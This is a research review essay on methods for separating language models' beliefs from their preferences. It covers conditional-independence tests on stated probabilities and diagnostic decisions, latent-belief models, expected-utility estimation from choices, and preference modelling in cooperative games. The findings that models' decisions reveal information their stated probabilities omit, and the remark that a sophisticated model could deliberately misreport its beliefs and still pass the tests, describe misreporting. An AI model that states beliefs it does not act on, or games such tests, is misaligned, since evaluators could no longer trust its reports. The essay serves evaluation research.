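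Another explanation is that the models had not been acting on their stated probabilities. Their inferred costs changed substantially when the researchers showed them those probabilities, which would have given no new information to a model already acting on them. The prompt may have changed how the models weighed the errors, or it may have replaced the probabilities they were using with the ones they had stated. The fitted model attributes any such replacement to a change in costs, because it assumes that the language models were using their stated probabilities all along.

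### A test of the stated probability

A few months earlier, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had proposed a way to test that assumption without knowing how bad the model considers each kind of error. If the stated probability is the belief behind a decision, it should reflect all the information the model used to judge whether the patient is sick. Once we know the probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict the outcome.

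Suppose a model states a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 200 patients, then diagnoses half of them and clears the rest. If it acts on the 30 percent, its reasons for treating the patients differently are unrelated to their health, so the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 50 percent of the diagnosed patients are sick but only 10 percent of the cleared ones are, the model's decisions contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

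This tests whether the decision and the outcome are independent, given the stated probability. The probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 45 percent of the patients in both groups were sick, the model would pass despite underestimating the risk. The test also allows for noise that is unrelated to the outcome.

A model could pass the first test by stating random probabilities and making random decisions. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which requires the model to shift towards actions that are better for sick patients as its stated probability rises. They prove that if nothing is known about the model's preferences, these two conditions are all that can be tested from its decisions and stated probabilities. Whenever both hold, some nearly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities would have behaved as the model did.

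The researchers applied the tests to the same four models and the same kinds of task, with 200 cases in each. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained further information about the outcome. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not change this.

To measure how much information the stated probability left out, the researchers predicted each patient's condition first from that probability alone and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15.2 percent for Llama, 6.2 percent for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, 5.1 percent for DeepSeek and 4.9 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning. The improvement was largest for heart disease, at 16.3 percent, and smallest for fever, at 2.1 percent. In several combinations the decision did not improve the prediction, although the formal test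 had found a dependence.

The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, their choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. In six more, the choices were consistent with the condition but may not have changed over parts of the probability range. Only Llama on the fever cases violated the condition.

The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of disease should equal the average of her chances with and without some further symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. The models often violated this rule, including those that did well on the other tests. Lu's method for separating beliefs from preferences relies on such averages, so applying it to these models would be risky.

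### What a failure can mean

A model that fails the conditional-independence test may be withholding information, but one less worrying explanation is that it reports its probabilities too coarsely. Suppose a model acts on a 20 percent risk for half its patients and a 40 percent risk for the other half, but reports 30 percent for everyone when asked. If it diagnoses only the higher-risk group, and the risks it acts on are accurate, 40 percent of the diagnosed patients will be sick, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The model fails the test because its decisions predict who is sick even among patients with the same reported risk.

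Random variation in the answers has the same effect. In the later study of costs, repeated answers to the same probability question typically differed by about 10 percentage points. A decision made in a separate conversation can therefore contain information about the patient that a single answer does not.

Some of this variation may come from the model's reasoning rather than from noise in the reporting. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models start reasoning about a case in five different ways, then asked for a probability five times after each start. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning the model had started. A model that reasons before it answers may therefore form one view of a patient when it states a probability and a different view when it makes the decision in another conversation. Using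 separate conversations keeps the first answer from influencing the second, but the two answers may not reflect the same belief.

A model could also fail the test because of its preferences. Suppose it is less likely to clear older patients than younger ones at the same risk, and older patients are more often sick than its stated probabilities suggest. Its decisions will then help to predict who is sick. Yamin and colleagues rule out this explanation by assuming that a given kind of mistake is equally bad for every patient. They have good reason to, because if this could vary from patient to patient, the variation could explain any behaviour without reference to beliefs. But under their assumption, the test may count a preference as missing information.

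### What a pass leaves open

Passing both tests would not show that the model acts on the probability it states. The model that acts on twice its stated odds would also pass. It acts on 18 percent when it states 10 percent, and on 75 percent when it states 60 percent. The stated figure determines the one it acts on, so the decision adds no information about the outcome beyond what the stated figure gives, and the model passes the first test. It passes the second because the two figures rise together. Its costs are still unknown, like those of the doctor who doubled every patient's odds.

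The tests can therefore show that a stated probability leaves something out, but not that it is consistently exaggerated. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to "failing to falsify" the stated belief than to proving it. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Many questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each case and looked for one hidden number that would explain all the answers, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief. Three questions asked about the probability in different forms, and 13 asked for decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher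 result.

For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that the log-odds of acting equal

α + β log(z / (1 − z))

where z is the hidden belief and β is positive. The constants can differ between questions, but z is the same for every question about a case. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which are from a later generation than GPT-5 but not OpenAI's newest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. It predicted the weaker models' decisions much less well.

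These results are good evidence that one quantity, z, underlies a capable model's answers. They don't by themselves determine its value, because Smolin and Wilder fix its scale by assuming that the stated probability equals z on average. A model that always acted on twice its stated odds would fit equally well, with different constants for its decisions.

Twelve of the decision questions provide better evidence about the scale because their instructions specified the stakes, in three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 20 percent, the model was instructed to act if the probability was above 20 percent, told that a missed case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win four points or lose one. If the model adopts the instructed stakes, its utility is known, so its decisions reveal the probability it acts on.

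GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its thresholds differed little between the three versions. Under the first instruction, a model that acted on twice its stated odds would start acting at a stated probability of about 11 percent instead of 20. In the version with costs, it could offset this error by treating a missed case as only twice as bad as a false alarm, but the first version mentions no costs. Agreement across all three versions therefore makes it unlikely that the model consistently acted on higher odds than it stated, at least for decisions with explicit instructions. It might still act on a different probability when nobody mentions thresholds or costs, since the earlier study found that explicit probabilities changed how models decided.

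Weaker models often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to take an equivalent action. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. If so, the other two versions of the question did not bring out this preference.

### Beliefs and utilities from choices alone

Asking for probabilities would be unnecessary if choices could reveal beliefs and utilities together. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied how much can be learned this way. The model chooses between uncertain options, each of which can lead to several consequences. Its beliefs about an option depend on the option's features, and it values the option at the probability of each consequence times its utility, added together. The log-odds of choosing one option over another are

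choice sensitivity × difference in expected utility

Choice sensitivity is the inverse of the noise scale. Helzner normalises utility instead of noise, setting the worst consequence to 0 and the best to 1, so sensitivity has to be estimated. A sensitivity of zero means choosing at random, and a very high one means almost always choosing the better option.

Helzner simulated choosers with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters from their choices. He recovered sensitivity well, with 90 percent intervals that contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, although the intervals were wider for choosers with high sensitivity. Choices identify only the product of sensitivity and the differences in expected utility, so recovering sensitivity also depended on the range of values he assumed beforehand and on the options he used.

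Beliefs and utilities were much harder to recover because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose the middle consequence has a utility of 0.5, and a chooser believes an option has a 40 percent chance of producing it and a 30 percent chance of producing the best one. The option's expected utility is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the middle consequence had a utility of 0.25 and the same chance, but the chooser gave the best one a 40 percent chance. In the simulations, the estimates had wide intervals, and errors in beliefs tended to occur with errors in utilities.

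Adding lotteries with known odds should help separate preferences from beliefs, because the chooser's own beliefs don't interfere if they accept the stated odds. Helzner proves that choices between lotteries identify both utility and sensitivity if there are enough lotteries and they are sufficiently different. With three consequences, at least three lotteries are necessary.

He then ran 100 simulations comparing a set of 50 choices with uncertain options to a set in which 25 of those were replaced by choices between known lotteries. The lotteries narrowed the interval for utility by a median of 0.8 percent and did not measurably reduce the error in the utility estimate. They didn't improve the estimate of sensitivity either, whereas doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced its error by 27 percent.

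### Identification and precise estimation

The theorem is about identification, while the simulations show how well the parameters can be estimated from a finite sample. Two values of an identified parameter always produce different distributions of choices, but the difference may be so small that telling the values apart takes an enormous sample.

Suppose a chooser can have the middle consequence for certain or take an even chance of the best or the worst. If the middle consequence has a utility of 0.5, she picks it half the time. If its utility is 0.7 and her sensitivity is 1, which was typical of Helzner's simulated choosers, she picks it 55 percent of the time. In 25 choices, she would pick it an average of 12.5 times in the first case and 13.7 in the second. Chance alone commonly moves the count by two or three, so 25 choices are very weak evidence of which utility she has. Distinguishing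 the two reliably would take nearly 800 choices.

A chooser's preferences would be much easier to infer if her sensitivity were 20. With a utility of 0.7, she would pick the middle consequence 98 percent of the time, and 25 choices would usually be enough. Lotteries could therefore be more useful with a consistent chooser. They could also be more useful if the researcher selected them to be as informative as possible, which Helzner did not do and leaves for future work. The gain of under 1 percent is specific to his design and does not set a general limit on what can be learned from choices with known odds.

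In Helzner's simulations, beliefs depended on ten free numbers, and the options provided up to 14 independent comparisons of expected utility. The beliefs were therefore identified, at least locally, but hard to estimate. When he applied the method to real language models, the beliefs depended on 64 or 96 free numbers, and the options provided only 29 comparisons. Repeating the same choices could have made those comparisons more precise but would not have determined the beliefs.

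This application used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that are now several generations old. The models chose which insurance claims to investigate and which of several urns to gamble on, with 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose in both tasks. Helzner detected no such trend for Claude, but on the insurance task even an effect as large as GPT-4o's would have been too small to detect.

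Some of the urns had unknown odds, which many people dislike. Helzner warns that his model cannot separate this dislike from pessimistic beliefs or noise. A chooser who avoids an urn because its odds are unknown makes the same choice as one who expects to lose.

### Preferences with beliefs held fixed

In work they call utility engineering, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare outcomes directly, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. Researchers using this method don't need to know how likely a model thinks the outcomes are. But as Yamin and colleagues point out, it measures general preferences over outcomes, whereas their diagnostic tasks require a model to choose actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The comparisons don't show how a model would weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. In the diagnostic tasks, models' statements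 about how bad each error would be were a poor guide to their decisions.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, consider a different confusion, between selfishness and limited planning. A model that contributes little to a common fund may care little about the other player, or it may have failed to think beyond the current round. An analyst who assumes perfect planning would mistake that failure for selfishness.

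They therefore estimate preferences and decision errors together. The preferences are weights on the players' earnings, the inequality between players and the effect on the environment. The errors include ignoring or underweighting later rounds, repeating the previous action and choosing at random. Like Shen and colleagues, they normalise the weights so that the absolute values of the three main ones add up to one.

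The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, which are recent but much smaller than the leading models. Each model played three games with a scripted partner, with 500 versions of each game. The researchers repeated 100 of these versions ten times to measure how much a model's choices varied under identical conditions. They also gave the models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten established and five designed for the study.

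Allowing for errors improved predictions of held-out choices. Preferences estimated in one game also helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from the separate tests did not do so consistently. Instructing the models to adopt a particular set of priorities broadly had the intended effect, though the effect varied between models and games.

Abels and colleagues disclose the partner's rule in the prompt and assume that the model uses it to plan, rather than estimating what the model believes about its partner. If a model contributed less because it expected its partner to break the rule, they could mistake its distrust for selfishness or poor planning.
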